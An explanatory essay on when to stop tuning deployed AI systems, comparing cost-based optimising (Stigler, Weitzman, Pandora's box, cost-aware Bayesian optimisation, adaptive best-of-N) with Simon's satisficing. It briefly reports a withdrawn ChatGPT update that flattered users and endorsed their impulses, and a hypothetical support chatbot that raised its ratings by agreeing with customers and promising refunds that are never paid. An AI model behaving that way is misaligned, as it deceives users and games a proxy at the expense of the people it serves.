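# Satisficing versus optimising when tuning a deployed AI system

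## What tuning a deployed AI system involves

Tuning an AI system means adjusting its settings to raise a measured score. Developers tune a system before release, and operators keep tuning it while it is in use, for example by retraining spam filters, reweighting news feeds or rewriting the instructions that steer chatbots. A *configuration* is one complete choice of settings. The *intended goal* is what the operator wants from the system, such as getting customers' problems solved. This goal is usually hard to measure directly, so tuning aims to raise a *proxy*, a measured score that only approximates the goal. There is almost always another configuration to try, so someone has to decide when to stop, and there are several competing views on how to decide.

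### What operators can change

Some settings, called hyperparameters, control the training process and take effect only when the operator trains the model again. They are distinct from the numbers that the model learns from data. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) gives the learning rate as a major example, which sets how large a step the training algorithm takes each time it corrects the model. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple classifier with seven hyperparameters that sorts product reviews into positive and negative. One of the seven sets whether to discard certain very common words. After tuning, the classifier reached 91.56% accuracy, while the best neural network in the same comparison reached 92.22%.

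Changing the reward weights also requires a round of training. Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, the training program rates them, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses like those that rated well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company considers when it chooses these ratings for ChatGPT: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, and in line with its written rules for the model, and whether users like them. The reward weights set how much each rating counts. A developer who puts more weight on user approval and less on correctness will get a different chatbot from the same starting model.

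Engineers can change other settings without retraining the model. Many classifiers output a probability, and a decision threshold, 0.5 by default, turns it into a yes or a no. A hospital that would rather admit a healthy person than miss an illness might lower the threshold to 0.3. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hyperparameter Optimization* that an engineer can vary the threshold freely after building the model, so tuning it takes little computation.

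Ranking weights decide the order of posts in a feed. Twitter published its formula in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that the system predicts the probability of each action a user might take on a tweet, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds the results. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a file released with the code gave a like a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 27. With those weights, a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to a tweet's score, and a 1% chance of a reply adds 0.27. Halving the weight on replies would reorder the feed without changing any of the predictions.

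In systems built on language models, the operator can also change the *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and control code that turn the model into a working agent. A harness edit may be as small as adding a check that repairs a malformed request before it reaches a tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two edits to the company's programming agent. In March 2026, engineers lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. In April, they added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer.

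### Reward models and best-of-N

No company can pay people to rate every answer a chatbot gives, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict human judgements. It learns from raters who compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Given a question and an answer, it outputs a score, and it can do so millions of times a day. The score is a proxy for a proxy, because the reward model only approximates the raters' choices, which themselves only approximate what the operator wants.

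A reward model can steer training, as above, or it can select among finished answers through *best-of-N*. The chatbot writes N candidate answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. An operator can change N, for example by raising it from 4 to 16. If the candidates are independent draws, the selected answer ranks on average at the fraction N/(N+1) of the way up the range of answers the chatbot could give, ordered by the reward model's score. That is the 50th percentile for a single answer, the 80th for N = 4 and about the 94th for N = 16. The computation needed grows in proportion to N, while each additional candidate raises the average percentile by less. An answer at the 94th percentile by the reward model's score may rank higher or lower by actual usefulness.

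### One turn of the loop

The procedure is much the same in any setting. Bischl and colleagues describe a loop in which a tuner, usually a program, proposes a configuration, scores it, stores the result in an archive and proposes again. Tuners differ mainly in how they propose. Grid search tries every combination of a list of values, and random search draws combinations at random. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the archive and uses it to pick the next candidate, favouring regions that look promising or are unexplored. Franceschi and colleagues cite the example of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, where tuning by Bayesian optimisation raised the win rate against its own earlier configuration from 50% to 66.5%.

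The configuration with the best measured score so far is the *incumbent*. Each new candidate either replaces it or goes into the archive as a failure. The gap between the incumbent's score and the best attainable score is the *simple regret*. If the best possible configuration would score 82 and the incumbent scores 79, the simple regret is 3 points. An operator almost never knows the simple regret, because that would require having already found the best configuration. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines a similar quantity, the gap in true error on new data between the incumbent and the best configuration in the whole search space, and calls it generally impractical to compute.

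To score candidates fairly, engineers divide their data into three parts. As *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains, they use the training set to produce the candidate models, the validation set to estimate how well each will do on new cases, and the test set to make a final estimate for the model they choose. Where data are scarce, they often replace the validation set with cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, train ten times with a different part held out each time, and average the ten scores.

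A separate test set is needed because the search uses the validation data to choose a configuration. Although those data are also new to the model, the best validation score tends to overstate how accurate the chosen configuration will be on other data. Bischl and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and guesses at random between two equally common classes. Its hyperparameters have no effect, and its true accuracy is always 50%. If someone tunes it anyway, the best validation score will tend to rise as they try more configurations, because some will score well by chance. With 100 validation cases and 100 configurations, the best configuration will typically get a little over 60 cases right. On a fresh test set, its accuracy will fall back to about 50%.

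The same division appears in current work on agents. In *Beyond Prompts*, Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tuned harnesses at Airbnb with a "repair" set for inventing and trying edits, a "gate" set for accepting candidates, and a "scorecard" set that the search never touched. On one benchmark, these sets held 100, 100 and 600 cases. On another, the scorecard revealed that some runs had returned a harness that did 13.5 percentage points worse than the untuned one.

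Operators run A/B tests to learn how people will react to a change, which stored data cannot show. An A/B test randomly assigns live users to the current configuration or the new one and compares what the two groups do. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be due to chance is an effect of the configuration. Before a release, OpenAI runs such tests on a small share of ChatGPT users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

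When the search stops, the operator releases the incumbent. A retrained model usually goes through one more step first. The *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes how the engineer takes the configuration with the highest average cross-validation score and trains it again on all the training data. This happens at the end of the search, or once "sufficient search rounds have been performed", though the tutorial doesn't specify how many rounds are sufficient. The operator can also withdraw a change after release. Anthropic shipped its 25-word instruction after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, then found a 3% drop on one test in a broader set and withdrew the instruction four days after launch.

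### Three reasons to stop

Discussions of when to stop tuning often treat three different problems as one: trials cost money, scores are noisy, and the score may measure the wrong thing.

The most obvious difficulty in tuning is the time and money it takes. Franceschi and colleagues report that training one standard image classifier from scratch on a small dataset takes more than two hours on a rented cloud machine, and a search repeats the training for every candidate. Zhao and colleagues recorded spending $2 to $167 on model calls for a single harness search, depending on the method and the task.

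The problem with guessing at random is that validation scores are noisy. Each score comes from a limited sample, so it differs from the true value by chance. Bischl and colleagues note that this does no harm as long as the scores still rank the candidates correctly. After very many trials they may not, and the search can then replace a good candidate with a worse one that scored higher by chance.

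Even a perfectly precise score can measure something other than the goal. OpenAI treats its offline evaluations as a proxy for how useful a model is to its users. In April 2025, an update did well in both those evaluations and A/B tests, but it turned out to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and the company withdrew it within days.

Suppose a company tunes a support chatbot on user ratings by trying different prompts and values of N. The proxy is the share of rated conversations that get a thumbs-up, which can differ widely from the intended goal of solving the customer's problem. The company could phone a sample of customers a week later to check whether their problems were solved, but the search does not use those calls.

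| Trials so far | Incumbent's thumbs-up rate | Problems solved a week later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 60% |
| 5 | 76% | 66% |
| 10 | 79% | 64% |
| 20 | 80% | 61% |
| 40 | 81% | 58% |
| 60 | 81.2% | 57% |

Suppose that a trial costs $2,000 and that the company values each point of thumbs-up rate at $50,000. If we take the ratings at face value, trials 21 to 40 cost $40,000 and are worth $50,000. Trials 41 to 60 also cost $40,000 but are worth only $10,000. On cost alone, the company should therefore stop at around trial 40.

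Suppose each configuration collects 2,000 ratings. Two equally good configurations can then easily differ by up to 2.5 points by chance. The total gain after trial 10 is within that margin, so noise is a reason to stop near that trial. If fifty more configurations all had a true score of 79%, the highest measured score would be expected to reach about 81% by chance.

Judging by the telephone calls, the chatbot got its ratings by solving problems up to trial 5, while later configurations got theirs by agreeing with customers and promising refunds that the company does not pay.

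The remedies differ as well. Cheaper trials would delay the cost-based stopping point but would not reduce the effect of luck. Collecting four times as many ratings per configuration would halve the margin of error and let the company detect smaller gains, but those gains would still be in thumbs-up and would not fix the missing refunds.

### Satisficing and optimising

*Optimising* means searching for the configuration with the best attainable score. *Satisficing*, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s, means searching until a configuration reaches an acceptable level, called the *aspiration level*, and then taking it. In the chatbot search, a satisficer with an aspiration level of a 75% thumbs-up rate stops by trial 5, whereas an optimiser sees 76% and continues. In practice, few optimisers reach the optimum. Franceschi and colleagues observe that hyperparameter search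 more often aims to find "reasonably good" configurations as quickly as possible than to find the best one. Both kinds of searcher therefore need a *stopping rule*, a condition that ends the search, and there are four main views on what it should be.

One view is that the operator should keep searching until the expected improvement from the next trial is worth less than the resources the trial would use. Another is that the operator should set a level that is good enough and take the first configuration that reaches it. A third is that the operator should stop early, while the score still tracks the goal, because a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target (Goodhart's law). A fourth is that the operator should protect the score, for instance with fresh test data and *guardrail metrics* (measures that must stay within set limits while another is optimised),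 and keep optimising until that protection fails.

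## The case for searching until another trial costs more than it gains

People who favour optimising count the cost of searching as part of the problem, and look for the policy that brings the operator the greatest benefit after subtracting that cost. They rarely claim that a search should run until it finds the best configuration. An operator who stops at a 79% thumbs-up rate, knowing that 82% may be attainable, can still be optimising, because the last three points may cost more than they are worth.

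### Search as a purchase

The argument comes from economics. *The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) asks how many sellers a buyer should visit when prices for the same product vary. In February 1959, Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet. A buyer who accepted the first price might overpay, but every further visit took time.

In Stigler's simplest example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller expects to pay $2.50. With two visits the expected lowest price is $2.25, with three it is $2.125, and with four about $2.06. Each visit saves half as much as the one before. Stigler's rule is to search until the expected saving from one more visit equals its cost, so a buyer who wants one unit and pays 10 cents per visit should visit three sellers.

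According to Stigler, returns diminish in this way whatever the distribution of prices, and a visit saves more when prices vary more or the buyer spends more. By the same reasoning, an operator tuning a system should search longer when configurations differ widely, and when more people use the system, because each point of improvement is then worth more.

This calculation gives a number of visits, which the buyer could settle before leaving home. A better rule accounts for what the buyer has already found, because a buyer who planned three visits and finds a $2 seller on the first has no reason to make the other two.

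### The reservation value

Suppose that every trial costs c, measured in the same units as the score. Suppose also that each new configuration's score, X, is an independent draw from a distribution the operator knows, and that the operator can always go back to the incumbent. If the incumbent scores y, one more trial gains X − y when X is higher and nothing otherwise. The expected gain is E[max(X − y, 0)], where E means the average over all the scores the trial might produce. It shrinks as y rises. The *reservation value*, z, is the score at which the expected gain equals the cost:

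c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

While the incumbent is below z, another trial is worth its cost even if it is the last one. Once the incumbent is above z, the next trial costs more than it gains on average, and so does every later trial, because the incumbent never gets worse. The operator therefore does not need to plan several trials ahead. The best policy is to run trials until one scores above z and then stop.

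If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a trial beats a score of z with probability 1 − z, and by an average of (1 − z)/2 when it does. The expected gain is therefore (1 − z)²/2, and setting this equal to the trial cost c gives z = 1 − √(2c). A cost of 0.02 gives z = 0.8. One trial in five scores above 0.8, so the search takes five trials on average. Cutting the cost to a quarter of that, 0.005, gives z = 0.9 and only doubles the average search to ten trials.

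| | Cost 0.02 | Cost 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation value | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Average number of trials | 5 | 10 |
| Average score accepted | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Score minus total cost | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Best number of trials to fix in advance | 6 | 13 |
| Score minus total cost with that number | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The last two rows follow Stigler's approach of choosing the number of trials in advance. This approach does worse because the operator pays for all six trials even when the second one scores 0.97.

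In both columns, the score minus the total cost equals the reservation value, z. This is because, as Weitzman (1979) explains in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, z is also the expected value of the best possible search when there is an unlimited supply of identical options.

The optimal rule here is to take the first configuration that scores above z. When z is 0.8, someone watching the search could not tell this optimiser from a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8. The difference is that the optimiser calculates its threshold from the cost of a trial and the distribution of scores, and has to recalculate it when either changes.

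### Options that differ

Economists already knew the rule for identical options. Weitzman extended it to options with different costs and prospects, which he pictured as closed boxes in front of Pandora. Each box has a reservation value that depends only on that box. Pandora should open the boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop once her best find exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

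The order this produces can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a company is looking for a cheaper way to make a product and can develop either or both of two technologies:

- Alpha costs 15 to develop and takes one period. It saves 100 or 55, with equal probability.
- Omega costs 20 and takes two periods. It saves 240 with a probability of 20%, and otherwise nothing.

With interest at 10% per period, alpha on its own is worth 55.5 and omega only 19.7. The company should still develop omega first, because the whole search then has an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 if it starts with alpha. Weitzman's formula gives omega a reservation value of about 58 and alpha one of about 56. Omega will probably fail, but that is little reason to delay it, because the company can still fall back on alpha. For someone tuning a chatbot, it could likewise make sense to try a risky model change before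 a safe prompt change, even if the prompt change is better on average.

Weitzman's proof requires the boxes to be independent, so that opening one reveals nothing about the others. Configurations are seldom independent. Learning rates of 0.010 and 0.011, for example, usually give similar results, so testing one helps predict the result of the other. Weitzman warned that in such cases the optimal strategy "could be very complicated".

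### Expected improvement

Bayesian optimisation is designed for configurations whose scores are related. Its statistical model, typically a Gaussian process, predicts a score for every untried configuration, with a standard deviation that expresses the prediction's uncertainty. This uncertainty is small near configurations the tuner has tried and grows with distance from them. After each trial the tuner updates the model, which shifts all the predictions.

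To choose the next trial, many tuners calculate each configuration's *expected improvement*. This is the same quantity as before, E[max(X − y, 0)], with y as the incumbent's score and the model's prediction as the distribution of X. Suppose the incumbent has 80% accuracy. The model predicts 80.5% for configuration A, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 79% for configuration B, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is 0.54 points for A and 0.76 points for B. B is the better choice for the next trial even though it will probably be worse than the incumbent, because it has a fair chance of being several points better.

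A tuner can also use expected improvement to decide when to stop, ending the search when its highest value falls below a threshold. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that when one such rule ends the search, no configuration in the region under consideration can beat the incumbent by more than a fixed multiple of the threshold, provided that the true scores lie within the model's confidence bounds. The tuner still has to choose the threshold.

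### A stopping rule that counts the cost

*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sets the stopping threshold at the cost of the trial. The paper measures a search by its *cost-adjusted simple regret*, which is the gap between the best attainable score and the score the search reached, plus the total cost of its trials. A search that ends 3 points below the best attainable score after spending the equivalent of 2 points has a cost-adjusted simple regret of 5. One that ends 4 points below after spending the equivalent of half a point does better, at 4.5.

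Their rule ends the search when no untried configuration has an expected improvement greater than its own cost. If trying A would cost the equivalent of 0.6 points and trying B 0.9, the search above would stop. A has an 84% chance of beating the incumbent, but its expected improvement is too small to justify the trial.

This is Weitzman's stopping rule in another form. Each untried configuration has a reservation value, the score at which its expected improvement over that score would equal the cost of trying it. Xie and colleagues call this value the Pandora's Box Gittins index. The incumbent's score is at or above every index exactly when no untried configuration's expected improvement exceeds its cost. Unlike in Weitzman's setting, the tuner recalculates every index after each trial, because each result changes the predictions for the remaining configurations.

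Xie and colleagues prove a modest guarantee. When the model describes the scores correctly, and the tuner picks each trial either by the index or by expected improvement per unit of cost, the search's expected cost-adjusted regret is no worse than if it had stopped after the first trial. This holds because every trial before the search stops has an expected gain at least equal to its cost, so the search as a whole cannot lose on average. No rule could guarantee more in every case, because stopping at once is best when a single trial costs more than the entire range of scores.

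The theorem does not make the rule optimal, because expected improvement counts only what a trial might gain directly. A trial can also be worth running for what it shows about similar configurations, and a rule that leaves this out can stop too soon.

Xie and colleagues compared seven stopping rules on two collections of stored training results. LCBench covers 2,000 configurations of a neural network on each of 35 datasets, and NATS-Bench covers 32,768 network designs on each of three. On LCBench, they tried three prices for computing time. Depending on the price, their rule ranked in the top three on 21 to 26 of the 35 datasets when the tuner chose trials by the index, and on 24 to 28 when it chose them by expected improvement per unit of cost. The rule ranked first on 20% to 40% of the datasets.

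On six datasets, with a cap of 200 trials, the cost-aware rule stopped before the cap in 584 of 600 searches. A rule that ignores cost and stops only when the simple regret can be shown to be small reached the cap in 585 of 600. The cost-aware rule worked much less well when the tuner chose its trials by a method that ignores cost, and with one such method it never stopped before the cap.

At the main price the team reports for NATS-Bench, two simple heuristics that require neither a model nor a price had lower cost-adjusted regret on two of the three datasets. One stops after five trials in a row without improvement. The other stops when recent improvement is tiny compared with the spread of the scores so far.

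### How many answers to sample

The same reasoning applies to best-of-N sampling. Operators usually fix N in advance, as Stigler's buyer might fix the number of visits, so they pay for all N answers even if the second is excellent. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each answer as a box. All the answers to a question come from the same model, so the boxes are identical and the rule is again to stop at the first score above z.

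The operator does not know the distribution of scores for a new question, so the method of Kalayci and colleagues estimates it during sampling. The program first collects a minimum number of answers and fits a curve to the upper half of their scores. It uses this curve to estimate the reservation value, then raises the estimate by a margin because the sample is small. It revises the estimate after each new answer and stops when the best score so far exceeds it. Kalayci and colleagues prove that, when scores follow an exponential distribution and the confidence bounds hold, not knowing the distribution reduces the average payoff by about the mean reward of a single answer, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

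Rewards also need a common scale, because a reward of 3 may be outstanding for one question and poor for another. For each question, the method estimates the reward that only 1% of answers would exceed and uses it as a benchmark. It then converts each answer's reward into an *acceptance rate*, which stands for the probability that a user would accept the answer. An answer at or above the benchmark gets 1, and an answer one unit of reward below it gets 0.54. The operator states the cost of an answer as a fraction of the value of an accepted one.

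Kalayci and colleagues tested the adaptive method on 200 prompts with four open language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. They generated 960 answers for each combination and replayed them in 100 random orders. In nearly all cases, the method matched or beat the best fixed number of answers on value minus cost, without knowing that number in advance. When the adaptive and fixed methods used the same average number of answers, the adaptive method found the higher-scoring answer in more than 54% of comparisons at most cost levels.

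Kalayci and colleagues' main result is that their method needs 15% to 35% fewer answers than best-of-N for the same quality. That figure comes from a variant that does not use costs. The operator sets a target acceptance rate, such as 0.9, and the program stops at the first answer estimated to reach it. The paper offers this variant for cases where it is easy to define a good enough answer but hard to value a slightly better one. The saving is therefore evidence for deciding when to stop based on what the search finds, and it supports a satisficer who sets the target directly as much as an optimiser who calculates it.

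### Prices, beliefs and the score itself

To use any of these rules, an operator has to convert the money or computing time a trial takes into units of the score. Xie and colleagues give the example of someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds of computing to raise accuracy by 0.01, which makes each second worth 0.00001 in accuracy. For the support chatbot, a trial cost $2,000 and a point was worth $50,000, so a trial was equivalent to 0.04 points. The $2,000 appears on an invoice, but the $50,000 is a guess about how ratings affect the business.

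A rough guess at the cost of a trial may be adequate. In the example with scores between 0 and 1 and a true cost of 0.02, an operator who thinks a trial costs a quarter of that will hold out for a score of 0.9, run ten trials on average and end with 0.75 after costs. One who thinks it costs four times as much will accept 0.6, run two or three trials and also end with 0.75. The best possible result is 0.80, so a fourfold error in either direction loses about 6%. An operator who has a budget instead of a price per trial can derive the price from the budget. Xie and colleagues divide the most the search could be expected to gain by the budget left after the first trial, and prove that a search at this price stays within the budget on average.

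Mistaken beliefs about the scores can do much more harm. Suppose the operator assumes that scores go up to 1 and rejects anything below 0.8, but no configuration can score above 0.75. The search will never end, although the right policy was to accept anything above about 0.58. The shape of the distribution matters as well as its range. With an average score of 0.5 and a trial cost of 0.02, the best policy takes five trials on average if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 25 if they follow an exponential distribution, in which a few configurations score far above the rest.

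Stigler acknowledged this problem, writing that a buyer in a wholly new market has no idea how much prices vary and so no idea how much searching is rational. He left the matter to others, and later work has dealt with part of it. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, for instance, solved a version in which the searcher learns while choosing among distinguishable options. In the example above, twenty trials without a score over 0.75 would be strong evidence against a range up to 1, since the probability of such a run would be about 0.3% if the range did extend that far.

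Learning takes trials, however, and early estimates are unreliable. Xie and colleagues found that their model fluctuated so much at first that it could trigger a stop for no good reason, so they let no rule end a search during an initial period, which was 20 trials in the main experiments. Someone also has to choose that number, and finding the best one would itself take effort. The satisficer's regress objection starts from this problem.

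The guarantee also depends on the model being right. In one set of experiments, the tuner had to predict each trial's cost as well as its score. On a dataset of census records, the cost-aware rule then had a higher average cost-adjusted regret than stopping after the initial evaluations, an outcome the theorem rules out when its assumptions hold.

The most serious limitation is that the rule takes the value of the score for granted. On LCBench, the tuner searched using validation scores, while Xie and colleagues measured the result on test data. On the 21 datasets where their rule ranked in the top three at the middle price, the 20 best configurations by validation score and the 20 best by test score overlapped by 84% on average. On the other 14 datasets, the overlap was only 36%. They caution that this does not establish the cause, but a search can hardly do well on test data if validation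 scores pick out the wrong configurations. (Chance error in the scores can also be a reason to stop, whatever trials cost.)

The cost rule ended the support chatbot's search at around trial 40, long after the share of solved problems had begun to fall. An optimiser can fairly reply that the score was at fault. If the company had valued solved problems instead of ratings, the same calculation would have shown that the trials after the fifth did harm.

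But the company did not have that score during the search, and a lower cost per trial would have made things worse. In the example with evenly spread scores, reducing the cost of a trial from 0.02 to 0.00005 raises the reservation value from 0.8 to 0.99 and the average search from 5 trials to 100. An operator following the rule would therefore keep raising the score for longer, whether or not it still tracked the goal.

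## The case for taking the first configuration that is good enough

To calculate a reservation value, an operator has to know what a trial costs, what a point of score is worth and how much the scores of untried configurations vary. People who favour satisficing say that operators seldom know these things. They recommend choosing an acceptable score, taking the first configuration that reaches it, and adjusting that score if the search proves easier or harder than expected.

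### Choosing without knowing the options

Herbert Simon, who developed this view, traced it to his 1934–5 study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds. As Simon (1978) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, two agencies ran the playgrounds together and seemed to agree on the aims, but they kept quarrelling over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children. According to his economics textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but nobody had any way to measure this.

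In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that economists assumed a rational person knows what will follow from every option, or at least the probabilities, and can rank any two outcomes. He found no evidence that people do these calculations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a simpler process in which the chooser examines options one at a time, sorts outcomes only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and takes the first satisfactory option.

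One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. One objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, though both are satisfactory. Simon answered that the seller may have to accept or reject each offer before the next one arrives, and so never gets to choose between the two. He also thought that sorting prices into only satisfactory and unsatisfactory could be a fair approximation when extra money matters less and less above some point.

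The first answer only partly fits tuning. An operator can return to an earlier configuration, which a house seller cannot do with an earlier offer, but cannot choose one that hasn't been tried. How well the second answer fits depends on the product. A spam filter that lets through one message a month has little left to gain, while a small improvement to a search engine may be worth millions.

Looking for a good option instead of the best one can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. In two positions he tried, a player who looked only for a clearly winning line needed to examine fewer than 100 variations.

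Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in a second paper, in 1956. That paper showed that an organism with very limited mental capacities can survive by satisficing, provided its rule suits its environment (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, *Satisficing*, 2022).

### Moving the level

Artinger and colleagues summarise Simon's procedure in three steps:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets or exceeds the level, and take that option.
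3. If no option does so within a fixed period, change the level by a set amount and return to step 2.

Simon expected the aspiration level to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and to rise when they are easy to find. An operator who reaches a 75% thumbs-up rate on the first trial might aim for 80% in the next round of tuning. Lowering the level matters more than raising it, because a search can go on for ever if no configuration meets the level.

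In the earlier example, where each trial deducted 0.02 from the score, an operator who expected scores up to 1 would accept nothing below 0.8, and the search never ended because no configuration scored above 0.75. Suppose the operator instead lowers the threshold by 0.1 after every five trials without success, and takes the incumbent if it already meets the new threshold. The table gives the average score after the deductions for all trials.

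| Policy | Scores go up to 1 | Scores go up to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for someone who knows the range | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Level fixed at 0.8 | 0.80 | Never ends |
| Level starts at 0.8 and falls | 0.79 | 0.52 |

Letting the level fall loses almost nothing when the operator guessed the range correctly, and it preserves most of the value when the guess was wrong. But the step size matters a great deal. If scores never exceed 0.75, an operator using steps of 0.01 instead of 0.1 would run about 36 trials, which would use up almost all of the value.

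A searcher who finds no option that meets the target can lower the target, but Simon noted that a more persistent searcher looks for new kinds of option instead. If no prompt gets the support chatbot to 75%, the company can try a different model before it settles for 70%.

There is good evidence that people search this way. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of used-car dealers who sell online, nearly all of whom start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells. Dealers with more competitors nearby wait less time before each cut. Participants in a laboratory experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin examined options one by one and stopped when they found one above their aspiration level. The method's popularity alone does not show how well it works.

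### Measures with no common unit

An operator usually cares about several things. Simon gives the example of someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. To find the best job, that person would have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. A satisficer can set a minimum for each criterion and take the first job that meets them all.

The support chatbot's operator might likewise require a thumbs-up rate of at least 75%, replies within three seconds, and a cost of no more than four cents per conversation. The operator then doesn't have to decide how much a second of waiting is worth, but would accept a configuration with a 75% rate and three-second replies and reject one with a 90% rate and 3.1-second replies. Most operators would want the second one, which suggests they have some idea of how to trade one measure against another.

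### Is this just optimising with the costs counted?

Many economists have thought so, because an optimiser's reservation value is a threshold that works just like an aspiration level.

Simon knew this because he had derived such a threshold himself, in an appendix to the 1955 paper that works out the lowest price a house seller should accept on each day. That price equals the average the seller would get by refusing today's offers and choosing as well as possible from tomorrow on. Suppose one offer arrives each day, anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000 with equal probability, and the seller must take whatever comes on day four. The day-four offer averages $15,000, so the seller should refuse anything lower on day three. With that policy, a seller who reaches day three gets $16,250 on average, so that is the lowest acceptable price on day two. The same calculation gives about $16,950 for day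 one.

Simon observed that the seller needs almost complete information about the offers likely to come on every later day. A seller who lacks it can start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust. The point of Simon's whole theory was that people generally do not know what searching will cost or what it will bring, so advice that depends on these quantities does not help them.

Stigler published his theory of search six years later, and Simon complained in his Nobel lecture that Stigler had poured the idea "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". In *Striking a Blow for Sanity in Theories of Rationality* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reports that Simon once half-joked that he had considered suing authors who used his term "bounded rationality" for models of this kind.

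Gigerenzer objects that counting the costs of search makes the chooser's task harder. A buyer who stops when another visit would cost more than it saves has to predict both the savings and the costs of future visits. Instead of knowing all the prices, as the simpler theory required, the buyer in this supposedly more realistic theory needs a statistical model of them and the mathematics to derive a stopping point from it.

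Artinger and colleagues argue that the case for satisficing depends on what the searcher knows. When the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, optimal search is often a form of satisficing. Their examples include the "secretary problem", in which a manager interviews applicants in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants the best one. The best policy is to reject the first 37% and then take the first applicant who is better than all of them. The best of that first 37% serves as the aspiration level.

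The two approaches differ when nobody can list the possible options and outcomes in advance. An optimiser then has to replace the real problem with a simpler one whose answer can be calculated. Simon and his colleagues had done this when they wanted a rule for how much a factory should produce when demand fluctuates. They assumed that all the factory's costs followed quadratic curves, which made the best rule easy to compute and meant that managers needed to forecast only average sales. The rule was optimal for the simplified factory but at best satisfactory for the real one. Simon regarded this as one way of satisficing. The other was to look for a satisfactory answer to a more realistic problem, and he thought neither way was better in general.

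Tuning includes both kinds of problem. When a chatbot samples many answers to the same question, the program can estimate the distribution of their scores from the answers, as Kalayci and colleagues did. A threshold calculated from that distribution is much the same as an aspiration level, the score that counts as good enough. But when an engineer rewrites prompts or redesigns a harness, nobody can list all the possible configurations, and a calculated threshold depends heavily on assumptions about ones that no one has thought of.

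### The regress objection

An optimiser who counts the resources used by trials should also count those used in working out when to stop. The optimiser then has to decide how much time to give that calculation, which is another decision about when to stop. Gigerenzer presents a version of this regress due to the economist Reinhard Selten. The first task is to carry out a method that solves the problem, the second is to find that method, the third is to find a way of finding it, and so on, with each task taking time. Artinger and colleagues cite the economist John Conlisk for the same point, that if computation uses resources, then optimising the computation uses resources too, and so on without end.

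Xie and colleagues would have had to tune their stopping rule to find the best length for the initial period in which no rule could end a search. That tuning would itself have been a search that needed a stopping rule.

An engineer who wants to optimise a system has to do the calculation, so a well-known defence of optimising models in economics does not help them. The defence, which Gigerenzer attributes to Milton Friedman, is that a theory can treat people as if they optimised, and all that matters is whether it predicts their behaviour correctly. That may be a good answer for someone who studies buyers.

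A better answer is that the regress soon stops mattering. In the earlier example, a fourfold error about the cost of a trial lost only about 6%, so refining such an estimate gains little, and calculating how much to refine it gains even less. An optimiser can therefore stop after one rough calculation. But this reply covers only errors about cost, and errors about the range of scores did far more damage in the same example. And an optimiser who accepts a rough calculation because it is good enough is satisficing about the method instead of the configuration.

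Optimisers can make the same objection to satisficing. Someone has to choose the starting level, the waiting period and the size of each step, and the example above showed how badly a poor choice can turn out. Simon answered that people learn what to expect from earlier searches, as the car dealers did, and need no further calculation. He accepted that levels that adapt in this way might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimising with search costs included. This is plausible for a company that has tuned fifty similar chatbots, but a company tuning its first has no good way to get the numbers under either approach.

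### When a cruder rule is more accurate

So far, the argument has treated satisficing as a way to save effort at some cost in quality. Artinger and colleagues argue that simple rules can also give better results, even when thinking is free. They start from a standard formula in statistics:

average squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many possible samples. Variance measures how much an estimate changes from one sample to another. A threshold calculated from the first ten scores has little bias if the model is right, but another ten scores could have given a very different threshold. A fixed level of 75% may be too high or too low, but it does not depend on luck in the early trials. With little data, the fixed level may well be closer to the best threshold.

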